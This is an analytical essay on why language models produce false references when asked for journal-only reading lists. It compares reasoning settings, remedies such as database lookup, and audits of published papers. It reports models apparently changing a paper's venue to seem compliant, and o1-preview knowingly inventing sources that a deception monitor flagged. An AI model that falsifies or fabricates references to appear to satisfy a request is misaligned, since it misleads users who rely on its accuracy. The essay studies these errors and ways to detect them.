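But the reasoning can contain false facts. On the same questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Difficult questions cause more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found for some trivia questions. In a reading list, a conference paper could pass the check because the model recalls the wrong venue for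 it.

### How often the models gave a paper a false journal

Niimi reports that distortions rose with reasoning, but does not calculate what share of the papers from outside journals the models misreported. This share follows from the published percentages if no record counts as both a distortion and a violation:

share misreported = distortions / (distortions + violations)

For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, this is 27 / (27 + 33), or 45%.

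| Real papers from outside journals | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total listed | 199 | 60 | 182 | 97 |
| Under a conference or preprint server | 187 | 33 | 165 | 65 |
| Under a journal | 12 | 27 | 17 | 32 |
| Share under a journal | 6% | 45% | 9% | 33% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.2 listed fewer than a third as many of these papers but was more than seven times as likely to misreport each one. At the 6% rate it had without reasoning, it would have misreported about four papers instead of 27.

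This could happen even if the model never altered a venue it had recalled correctly. A model that rejects every paper it recognises as a conference paper is left with those it wrongly places in a journal. Suppose that GPT-5.2 makes this mistake for 6% of the conference papers and preprints it considers. It would have to consider about 450 of them, or 18 per topic, to make the mistake 27 times. It would place the other 423 correctly, rejecting 390 and listing 33. It would then have misreported the venues of 27 of the 60 it listed, or 45%.

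The same calculation for Gemini gives about 340 papers, or 14 per topic. These are large numbers of unsuitable candidates for a list of ten, but a long reasoning trace could contain them. Nobody has counted how many candidates the models considered.

### The Autoformer record

Niimi's published example of a distortion is the record for Autoformer, a forecasting model. With reasoning on, one of the two models gave the paper's authors, title and year correctly but misreported everything after them:

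| Field | The model's record | Correct record |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2021 | 2021 |
| Venue | *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* | NeurIPS |
| Volume and number | 35(10) | 34 |
| Pages | 1–15 | 22419–22430 |

The volume belongs to 2023, not 2021. The page numbers are also suspicious, because the journal numbers its pages continuously through each volume, so a tenth issue would not start at page 1.

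Niimi argues that the model must have memorised such a highly cited paper and changed its venue to satisfy the request. But models don't always recall the venue of a highly cited paper. GPT-4.1 placed the highly cited paper on retrieval-augmented generation in a journal even though the prompt did not require one.

A better test would be to ask the same model for the Autoformer reference many times, both with and without the restriction. If it nearly always answered "NeurIPS" without the restriction but often named a journal with it, the restriction would be the likely cause. If it often named the IEEE journal in both cases, the cause would be faulty recall.

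### Invented surveys

The models also invented more papers when they reasoned, though the increase for GPT-5.2 was small enough that it could be due to chance. One invented paper was "Privacy-preserving knowledge distillation: A review and outlook", by Zhang, Wang and Liu, in *IEEE Access*.

With reasoning, the models invented 57 papers, 25 of which were surveys. Niimi describes a survey in a broad journal as a good way to satisfy the restriction.

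The restriction may also lead a model to surveys because, in computer science, surveys often appear in journals even when the methods they describe appeared at conferences. A model looking for journal articles on knowledge distillation might therefore start by naming real surveys, then invent more when it can't recall any others.

To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know how many of the real journal articles were surveys. Niimi does not report this, or how many of the 35 papers that the models invented without reasoning were surveys. If surveys were just as common among those 35, reasoning would not be the cause of the pattern.

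### Were the models trying to please the user?

Niimi suggests that the distortions are a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear instead of the truth. On this view, reasoning lets a model detect that a paper breaks the restriction, and the model then changes the venue so that the list appears to comply.

Research on sycophancy offers limited support, because reasoning usually makes models less sycophantic. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added a wrong suggestion to questions and measured how often six models adopted it. The table shows results for three of the models on questions they had answered correctly before the user suggested a wrong answer.

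| Model | Adopted the suggestion without reasoning | Adopted it with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Feng and colleagues also found that models sometimes used invented facts or faulty calculations in their reasoning to justify the suggested answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that sycophancy also appears in the reasoning of models that process images. On one task, giving a model back the reasoning it had produced without pressure corrected most of its sycophantic answers.

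Unlike these tests, Niimi's request never claims that Autoformer appeared in a journal, so the model has no false opinion to agree with. GPT-5.2 also usually met the request honestly when it reasoned. Even when it listed papers from outside journals, it gave the true type of venue for 33 of the 60 and named a journal for the other 27.

Another explanation Niimi proposes is that the models take a shortcut. A famous conference paper is easy to retrieve, so changing its venue may be easier than finding a real journal article. The prompt may also have contributed, because it did not allow a shorter list.

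The models' written reasoning could help settle the question, but Niimi did not examine it. If the reasoning gave Autoformer's venue as NeurIPS and the answer named an IEEE journal, the model would have replaced a venue it had recalled. Faulty recall would be more likely if the reasoning already named the IEEE journal. Even this evidence would not be conclusive, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

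Some evidence suggests that models can supply false references even when their own reasoning indicates a problem. *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes using GPT-4o to look for deception in 102,443 responses from o1-preview, an early reasoning model. GPT-4o flagged 43 responses (0.04%) in which o1-preview made up information and its reasoning suggested that it was aware of this. These cases mostly involved requests for articles, books or other sources that the model could not look up.

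OpenAI found no case in which the model deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request, which fits Niimi's interpretation. But the model invented these sources rather than attributing real papers to a different journal. OpenAI also doesn't report how often this happens when users ask only for references, and that rate could be much higher than 0.04%.

### Why accuracy rose for one model and fell for the other

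With reasoning, GPT-5.2's mean accuracy score rose slightly, while Gemini's fell. Niimi attributes the difference mainly to Gemini's greater use of distortion, but Niimi's figures do not support this, because distortions rose by 15 records in both models.

The difference lies in the other errors. A distorted record describes a real paper with wrong details, so we can subtract the distortions from all the records of that kind:

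| Number of records | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, some details wrong | 90 | 57 | 77 | 97 |
| Distortions | 12 | 27 | 17 | 32 |
| Other wrong details | 78 | 30 | 60 | 65 |
| No such paper | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |

Reasoning cut GPT-5.2's other wrong details by more than half, which outweighed its additional distortions and inventions. Gemini did not improve in this way and invented twice as many papers.

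One possible reason is that Gemini 3 Flash has memorized journal articles less well. Replacing a conference paper a model has memorized exactly with a journal article it has memorized only partly makes the list more compliant but less accurate. The models' reasoning settings also differed, so the comparison between them is not exact.

### When a model makes its own list first

In 2023, Abdin and colleagues tested a simple version of listing candidates and then checking them. They told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to list all of an author's books and then select those that met a condition. The table compares this with asking for the matching books directly. Both prompts asked for a short reason before each selected title.

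| Titles in the final answer | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, own list first | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, own list first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not by the author | 26% | 33% | 20% | 44% |
| By the author, breaks the condition | 24% | 19% | 36% | 30% |
| By the author, meets the condition | 51% | 49% | 44% | 26% |

As in Niimi's test, the models broke the condition less often but gave more false answers. Unlike GPT-5.2, they did not give a larger share of suitable answers. In their first lists, 42% of GPT-4's titles and 47% of GPT-3.5's were not by the author, and the selection step removed only some of these.

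In one case, the researchers asked GPT-4 for books with titles starting with "V" by Russell Humke Fitzgibbon, who wrote about Latin American politics. It began with "Vatican and the Kremlin" and "Vatican in World Politics", which fit the condition but are not by him. It then added four titles about the Catholic Church in European dictatorships, which are not by him and do not start with "V". The condition influenced the list of candidates, and the first false titles led to others on the same subject.

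Making a list first raised GPT-4's share of suitable titles from 50% to 57% when the title had to start with a certain letter, but lowered it from 77% to 38% when the title had to contain a city's name. These models had no special training in reasoning, so newer ones may use their lists better.

### Does reasoning help with other instructions?

Reasoning helps models follow some kinds of instructions but makes them worse at following others. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five Qwen3 models on the 541 prompts of IFEval with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction fell by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10–20% of the prompts went from success to failure or the reverse.

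With reasoning, compliance rose by 5.3 points for instructions that involve counting or coordinating parts of the answer. It fell by 8.5 points for instructions about exact form, where one stray punctuation mark can cause a failure. Changes in answer length caused part of that fall, which shrank to about two points when Senthil Kumar compared answers of similar length.

Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the groups were likely to differ on those results. But four models from another family, Hunyuan, showed the same pattern with the same groups. A request for journal articles resembles the first group, because the model has to choose suitable papers before it writes their details. Violations fell sharply in Niimi's test, which is consistent with this.

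A model can discuss an instruction in its reasoning and still not follow it. For the planning instructions, how relevant the reasoning was to the instruction had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02). *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that a small Llama model's attention to the instruction dropped more when reasoning made the answer worse. A model might therefore mention the journal restriction in its reasoning and still list a conference paper, as GPT-5.2 did in 11.6% of its entries.

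### Training a model to reason can weaken recall

Training a model to reason changes its weights, unlike turning reasoning on. Chen and colleagues tested distilled models, which had been trained on reasoning text written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The table compares two of them with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size and family, on lists of 15 references.

| Correct field | 14B, ordinary | 14B, distilled | 32B, ordinary | 32B, distilled |
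|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 29.1% | 10.9% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Authors | 7.1% | 3.4% | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Year | 27.4% | 21.5% | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Venue | 23.0% | 12.5% | 38.6% | 29.2% |
| DOI | 20.0% | 6.4% | 53.5% | 18.8% |
| All five fields | 2.9% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Although Chen and colleagues write that the distilled 32B model was worse on every field, it was slightly better on authors and, in lists of five, better on years. Its largest loss was in DOIs. They suggest that distillation favours the structure of reasoning over memory for facts.

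The required output format may have kept these models from reasoning much before answering. If so, the comparison shows the effect of distillation on their memory rather than the effect of reasoning. GPT-5.2's results show that reasoning can improve recall when the weights stay the same.

Training for reasoning also seems to make models less willing to leave a question unanswered. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models declined unanswerable questions less often than the instruction-tuned models they came from, and gave definite answers even when their reasoning expressed uncertainty. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in newer models and traces it to reasoning training by comparing these models with their instruction-tuned versions.

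In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that do not exist, reasoning models gave more false answers than other models. But more reasoning does not necessarily lead to more false answers, since GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, gave fewer at medium effort than at low effort. Whether a model admits that it has run out of journal articles may therefore depend more on its training than on how long it reasons.

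## Which remedies work, and which errors do reference checks miss?

Database lookups and agreement between models can remove most invented papers. They are less reliable at catching real papers attributed to the wrong journal. Nobody appears to have tested either remedy on requests for journal articles only. The table shows which errors each remedy could reduce.

| Remedy | Violations | Distortions | Fabrications | Evidence |
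|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing a shorter list | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Indirect |
| Removing entries that name a conference or preprint server | Yes | No | No | Calculation from Niimi's results |
| Keeping only papers that several models name | No | No | Yes | Large test |
| Switching off error-related neurons | No | No clear effect | Perhaps slightly | Small test |
| Looking references up in databases | Only with a venue filter | Partly | Yes | Large test |
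| Copying whole records from a database | Only with a venue filter | Yes, if the database is right | Yes, if the database is right | Mostly a proposal |

### Allowing a shorter list

Niimi's journal-only prompt did not allow fewer papers than requested. A user could ask for "up to ten" papers and accept an empty list. A model that ran out of journal articles could then stop rather than add a conference paper, change a paper's venue or invent a survey.

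The prompt in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* told models to cite only papers they were confident exist, but also asked for at least eight. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave about 3,400 references each, roughly half as many as the other models, and had the lowest fabrication rates (11.4% and 23.3%). The paper suggests that OpenAI may have trained them to cite only when confident. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave fewer references than most models but had the highest fabrication rate (56.8%), so a shorter list is not always more accurate.

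Encouraging models to answer "uncertain" changes how they judge finished references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models and other software detect errors in references. With the usual prompt, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 58.0% of the correct records in a small sample. When the prompt encouraged it to answer "uncertain", this fell to 25.0%, but the share of false records it caught also fell, from 91.4% to 80.0%. The effect could be larger or smaller when a model writes a reading list, because writing references is a different task from checking them.

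### Removing conference papers afterwards

A program could delete every entry whose stated venue is a conference or preprint server. This would remove all the violations, since Niimi defines violations by the venue the model wrote. The table shows what would remain of Niimi's 250 records per setting, assuming no record has more than one type of error.

| | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
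|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 187 | 33 | 165 | 65 |
| Kept | 63 | 217 | 85 | 185 |
| Kept: real journal articles | 31 (49%) | 163 (75%) | 53 (62%) | 123 (66%) |
| Kept: distortions | 12 (19%) | 27 (12%) | 17 (20%) | 32 (17%) |
| Kept: fabrications | 20 (32%) | 27 (12%) | 15 (18%) | 30 (16%) |

For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, the filter would leave two or three entries per topic. All of them would name a journal, but about half would be false. Some of the invented papers may have named conferences. If so, the filter would remove those too, and the result would be somewhat better.

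The filter works best on lists written with reasoning, where it is least needed. A program could also ask the model for replacements until the list is full, but the model could invent a paper or misstate a venue each time.

### Agreement between models

Different models rarely invent the same paper. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Repeating a request to one model, as described earlier, works similarly and needs only one provider.

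These figures may exaggerate the benefit. In some requests, the models chose from a supplied list of candidate papers, and it is unclear from the audit whether the agreement figures exclude those requests. Two models choosing from the same list will often name the same real paper, whatever they learned in training.

At least 24% of the references must have come from requests with a list, because the models fabricated 55.0% and 74.1% of references in the two versions without a list but only 41.7% overall. A cleaner test would count agreement only when the models answered from memory.

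Keeping only the titles that several models share also doesn't remove violations. Several models are likely to have memorized the same famous conference papers, so this filter could make a computer science list even less suitable for someone who wants journal articles. It doesn't catch distortions either, because the audit compared titles, authors and years with the databases but not venues. If three models listed Autoformer and each placed it in a different journal, the title would still count as confirmed.

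The same audit trained a classifier to recognise fabricated references from their text alone, using features such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. Its AUC was 0.876, and averaged 0.834 on references from models left out of its training data. The classifier is accurate enough to decide which references to check first, but not to accept or reject them.

### Switching off error-related neurons

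Chen and colleagues tried to reduce errors inside the model. Qwen2.5-32B has about 1.77 million neurons in its feed-forward networks. The researchers calculated how much each one contributed to its layer's output while the model processed a field:

contribution of neuron n = |aₙ| × ‖wₙ‖ / ‖y‖

Here aₙ is the neuron's activation, wₙ is its vector of output weights, y is the output of the whole feed-forward network, and double bars denote a vector's length. The researchers then used these contributions to predict whether the field was wrong, using a regression with a penalty that excluded most neurons. They repeated this on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that were selected in more than 60% of the repeats and whose activity predicted an error.

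This left 224 neurons for titles, 78 for authors, 129 for years, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. To test whether these neurons cause errors, the researchers multiplied their activations by a number β while the model wrote new references. A β of 0 switches a neuron off. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each row of the table shows the effect of switching off that field's neurons.

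| Field | Accuracy with no change | Error-related neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Titles and authors improved by more than six percentage points, but venues got worse by about as much as they did when random neurons were turned off. Halving the activity of the venue neurons left accuracy almost unchanged, at 41.1%. This method therefore does not clearly help with distortions.

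Even the gains are uncertain. Each condition used two citation styles, ten topics and five references per request, or about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references. Switching off a few random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, which suggests that small disturbances can change the results a lot. The largest improvement in venue accuracy, to 52.6%, unexpectedly came from amplifying the neurons linked to wrong DOIs.

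Amplifying the selected neurons had a much stronger effect. When β was 4, amplifying the title neurons reduced title accuracy to 4.7%. But it also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, so it may have damaged the model's output in general. The researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

Better recall would not prevent violations either, since a model can list a conference paper under its true venue.

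### Looking references up

Database lookup is the most reliable way to find invented papers. The *HALLMARK* test contains 2,526 records. The correct ones come mainly from five machine learning conferences, and most of the false ones are altered versions of real records. Kim and colleagues also built a checking program, bibtex-updater, which compares each record with several databases. They developed it alongside the test, so they treat the program's results as an upper limit.

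| Checker | Invented papers caught | Wrong venues caught | Preprints listed as published caught | Correct records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 93.4% | 85.1% | 74.2% | 41.1% |
| bibtex-updater | 100% | 44.7% | 67.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.1, shown bibtex-updater's result | 88.2% | 68.1% | 67.7% | 14.4% |

The program caught every invented paper but missed more than half of the wrong venues. According to Kim and colleagues, databases often do not distinguish between a paper being published at a venue and being available on arXiv. The false venues in this test were other conferences, so the program might do better or worse when the false venue is a journal.

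Some models caught more wrong venues from memory than the program did with databases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 93.6% of them and wrongly flagged 16.1% of correct records. A model may therefore be able to recognise a false venue for a paper it knows, even if it would sometimes write one itself. However, these papers came from leading conferences, and models tend to remember such papers well.

False alarms make such checks less useful because most published references are real. Suppose 20 of 1,000 references are false. Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 18 of them but also flag about 158 correct ones, so nine out of ten warnings would be mistaken.

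Giving a model search tools did not solve this problem. When GPT-5.1 could search three databases, it caught 96.7% of the false records but also flagged 47.8% of the correct ones, often because one database did not contain the paper. In a separate analysis of stored search results, flagging records missing from at least one database wrongly flagged 73% of correct records. Flagging only records missing from every database reduced this to 5%.

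The best results came from having the program handle the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Sonnet 4.6, which could use search tools. Together they caught 99.0% of the false records and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the correct ones, although this result also depends on a program designed alongside the test.

### Copying records instead of rewriting them

A model can still introduce errors after a successful lookup. When Kim and colleagues put findings from the program bibtex-updater into GPT-5.1's prompt, the model often contradicted them. It caught only 47.8% of records with the wrong authors, while the program alone caught 98.5%.

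A safer design would let the model choose a paper and have ordinary software copy its record from the database. The model would never write the volume or pages, so it could not alter them. An invented title would have no record to copy. The software could also filter by the venue in the record, which would remove conference papers however the model had described them. This design addresses all three types of error, but the list would be short if the model had suggested few journal articles.

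Copying a reference from a database also copies any errors in the record. Zhao and colleagues studied 111 million references and found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. A database may also label a conference paper as a journal article. Users often miss such mistakes, since 41.5% of the researchers surveyed by Xu and colleagues copy ready-made references without checking them.

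### What audits of published papers count

Large audits measure how many false references reach published work, but most check only whether the cited papers exist. Zhao and colleagues searched for each reference's title in two large databases, corrected titles that their software had misread, and then searched Google Scholar. They compared the share of unmatched titles with the share before language models came into wide use and attributed the increase to hallucination.

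By August 2025, that increase amounted to 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in a sample of biomedical papers and 1.91% on SSRN, a server used mainly by social scientists. The researchers estimated 146,932 non-existent references across these four collections for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued after August. About 79% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed moderation, and 85% of those in a set of bioRxiv preprints remained in the published journal versions.

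In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used a somewhat wider definition that also covers real papers cited with substantially wrong author lists. They found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one in twenty 2025 papers from NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They deliberately did not count differences in venue or year.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the main language processing conferences and found hallucinated references in 295, of which 275 appeared in 2025. Their definition seems to include false venues, since in the manual check they counted a reference as hallucinated if they found no such paper or if at least two important details, such as the venue and page numbers, were wrong.

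But few references reached that check. A program selected references that mentioned arXiv or one of the language processing conferences, and kept only those whose titles had no close match in the databases. A reference with a real title but a false journal and false page numbers would have met the definition of a hallucinated reference, but the program would have removed it before the researchers saw it.

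The Autoformer record described earlier would pass all three audits, because its title and authors are correct. Even a complete count of non-existent papers would therefore give little information about distortions.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that real titles with wrong details are rare compared with the non-existent references they counted. That may be true of published papers in general, but when Niimi asked GPT-5.2 for journal articles and let it reason, it produced as many distortions as fabrications. Authors who ask only for journal articles may therefore introduce more distortions than the average author.

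### Why auditors leave out wrong venues

Auditors have a good reason to ignore venue errors, because people made them long before language models existed. *Testing Our Foundations* found that most suspicious references in computing education papers had mismatched details, acceptable variations or ordinary mistakes, and that only 30 were hallucinated.

Reference-checking software also reports errors that do not exist. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 939 references, all from surveys of AI research, that an automated check could not confirm. It traced 78.5% of these failures to problems in reading the reference and 16.4% to broken identifiers, and found no close match for the remaining 5.1%. An audit that also flagged every difference in venue would produce many more false alarms.

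Researchers could apply the method of Zhao and colleagues to venues by counting, for each year, how often published references gave a journal for a paper that appeared only at a conference. The rate before 2023 would show how often people and databases make this mistake, and a later increase would suggest that language models had added to it. This would show whether distortions are common enough to matter, though it would not identify individual ones.

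### A check that finds false journals

For a single reading list, a reader or a program can find most of these errors in three steps:

1. Search for the exact title and confirm the authors. If no such paper exists, the record is probably a fabrication.
2. Find every published version of the paper and compare the type of venue with the record and with the request. If the record names a journal but the paper appeared only at a conference, the record is a distortion. If the record correctly names a conference, it is a violation.
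3. Compare the volume and year with the published version, and with each other.

The table applies these steps to records from Niimi's two studies.

| Record | Title exists? | Type of venue | Volume and year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of knowledge distillation in *IEEE Access* | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Fabrication |
| Autoformer in an IEEE journal | Yes | Record: journal. Paper: conference | Volume 35 is from 2023, not 2021 | Distortion |
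| Informer at AAAI | Yes | Both conference | Correct | Violation |
| Benchmarking graph neural networks in a journal | Yes | Both journal | Match each other, but both are wrong | Acceptable paper, wrong details |
| Switch Transformers at NeurIPS | Yes | Record: conference. Paper: journal | Match each other, but both are wrong | Acceptable paper, wrong venue |

The last two records show why a reader must compare the volume and year with those of the real publication, not just with each other. A mismatch between volume and year is a warning but doesn't prove an error, since an article can appear online well before its printed volume.

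The second step needs the most care, because the versions of a paper sometimes have slightly different titles. A program that stops at the first result could reject a correct journal reference because it found the conference paper. It also cannot rely on a database's "journal" field, which may contain conference proceedings. If the versions are unclear, the reader can check which article begins on the stated page of the journal issue.

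Nobody appears to have measured how well this procedure works on journal-only lists. The results for bibtex-updater suggest that an automated version could find nearly all the invented papers but miss many false venues unless its developers improved the second step. If it caught 45% of distortions, the same share of wrong venues that bibtex-updater caught, it would miss about 15 of the 27 that GPT-5.2 produced with reasoning.

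### New tools and conference rules

Reference checks are now cheap enough for conferences to run routinely. Russinovich and colleagues released a program that cost about four cents per paper when they ran it on a whole conference. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes CiteAudit, another open tool, which checks ten references in about two seconds with 97.2% accuracy. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged nearly half of the genuine references.

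Conferences do not agree on what these tools should look for. Kim and colleagues compared the 2026 rules of three major ones:

- ICML, a machine learning conference, counts a reference as hallucinated only if no document with a similar title can be found. It explicitly excludes a real but incorrect venue.
- ICLR, another machine learning conference, ran an automated check and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations. It described these as references to documents that did not exist or that had "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information".
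- ACL, a language processing conference, lists hallucinated references as grounds for rejection but does not define them.

The Autoformer record would be acceptable under ICML's definition but might not be under ICLR's. The definition also affects which tool ranks highest. The combination of bibtex-updater and Sonnet 4.6 led the original ranking, but bibtex-updater alone scored higher than the combination when Kim and colleagues counted every warning about a real paper as a false accusation.

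arXiv has tightened its policy as well, according to Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore. Tay also cites a count of fabricated references that rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. A rule against fabricated references gives authors a reason to confirm that each paper exists, but they could do that and still leave a false journal in the record.
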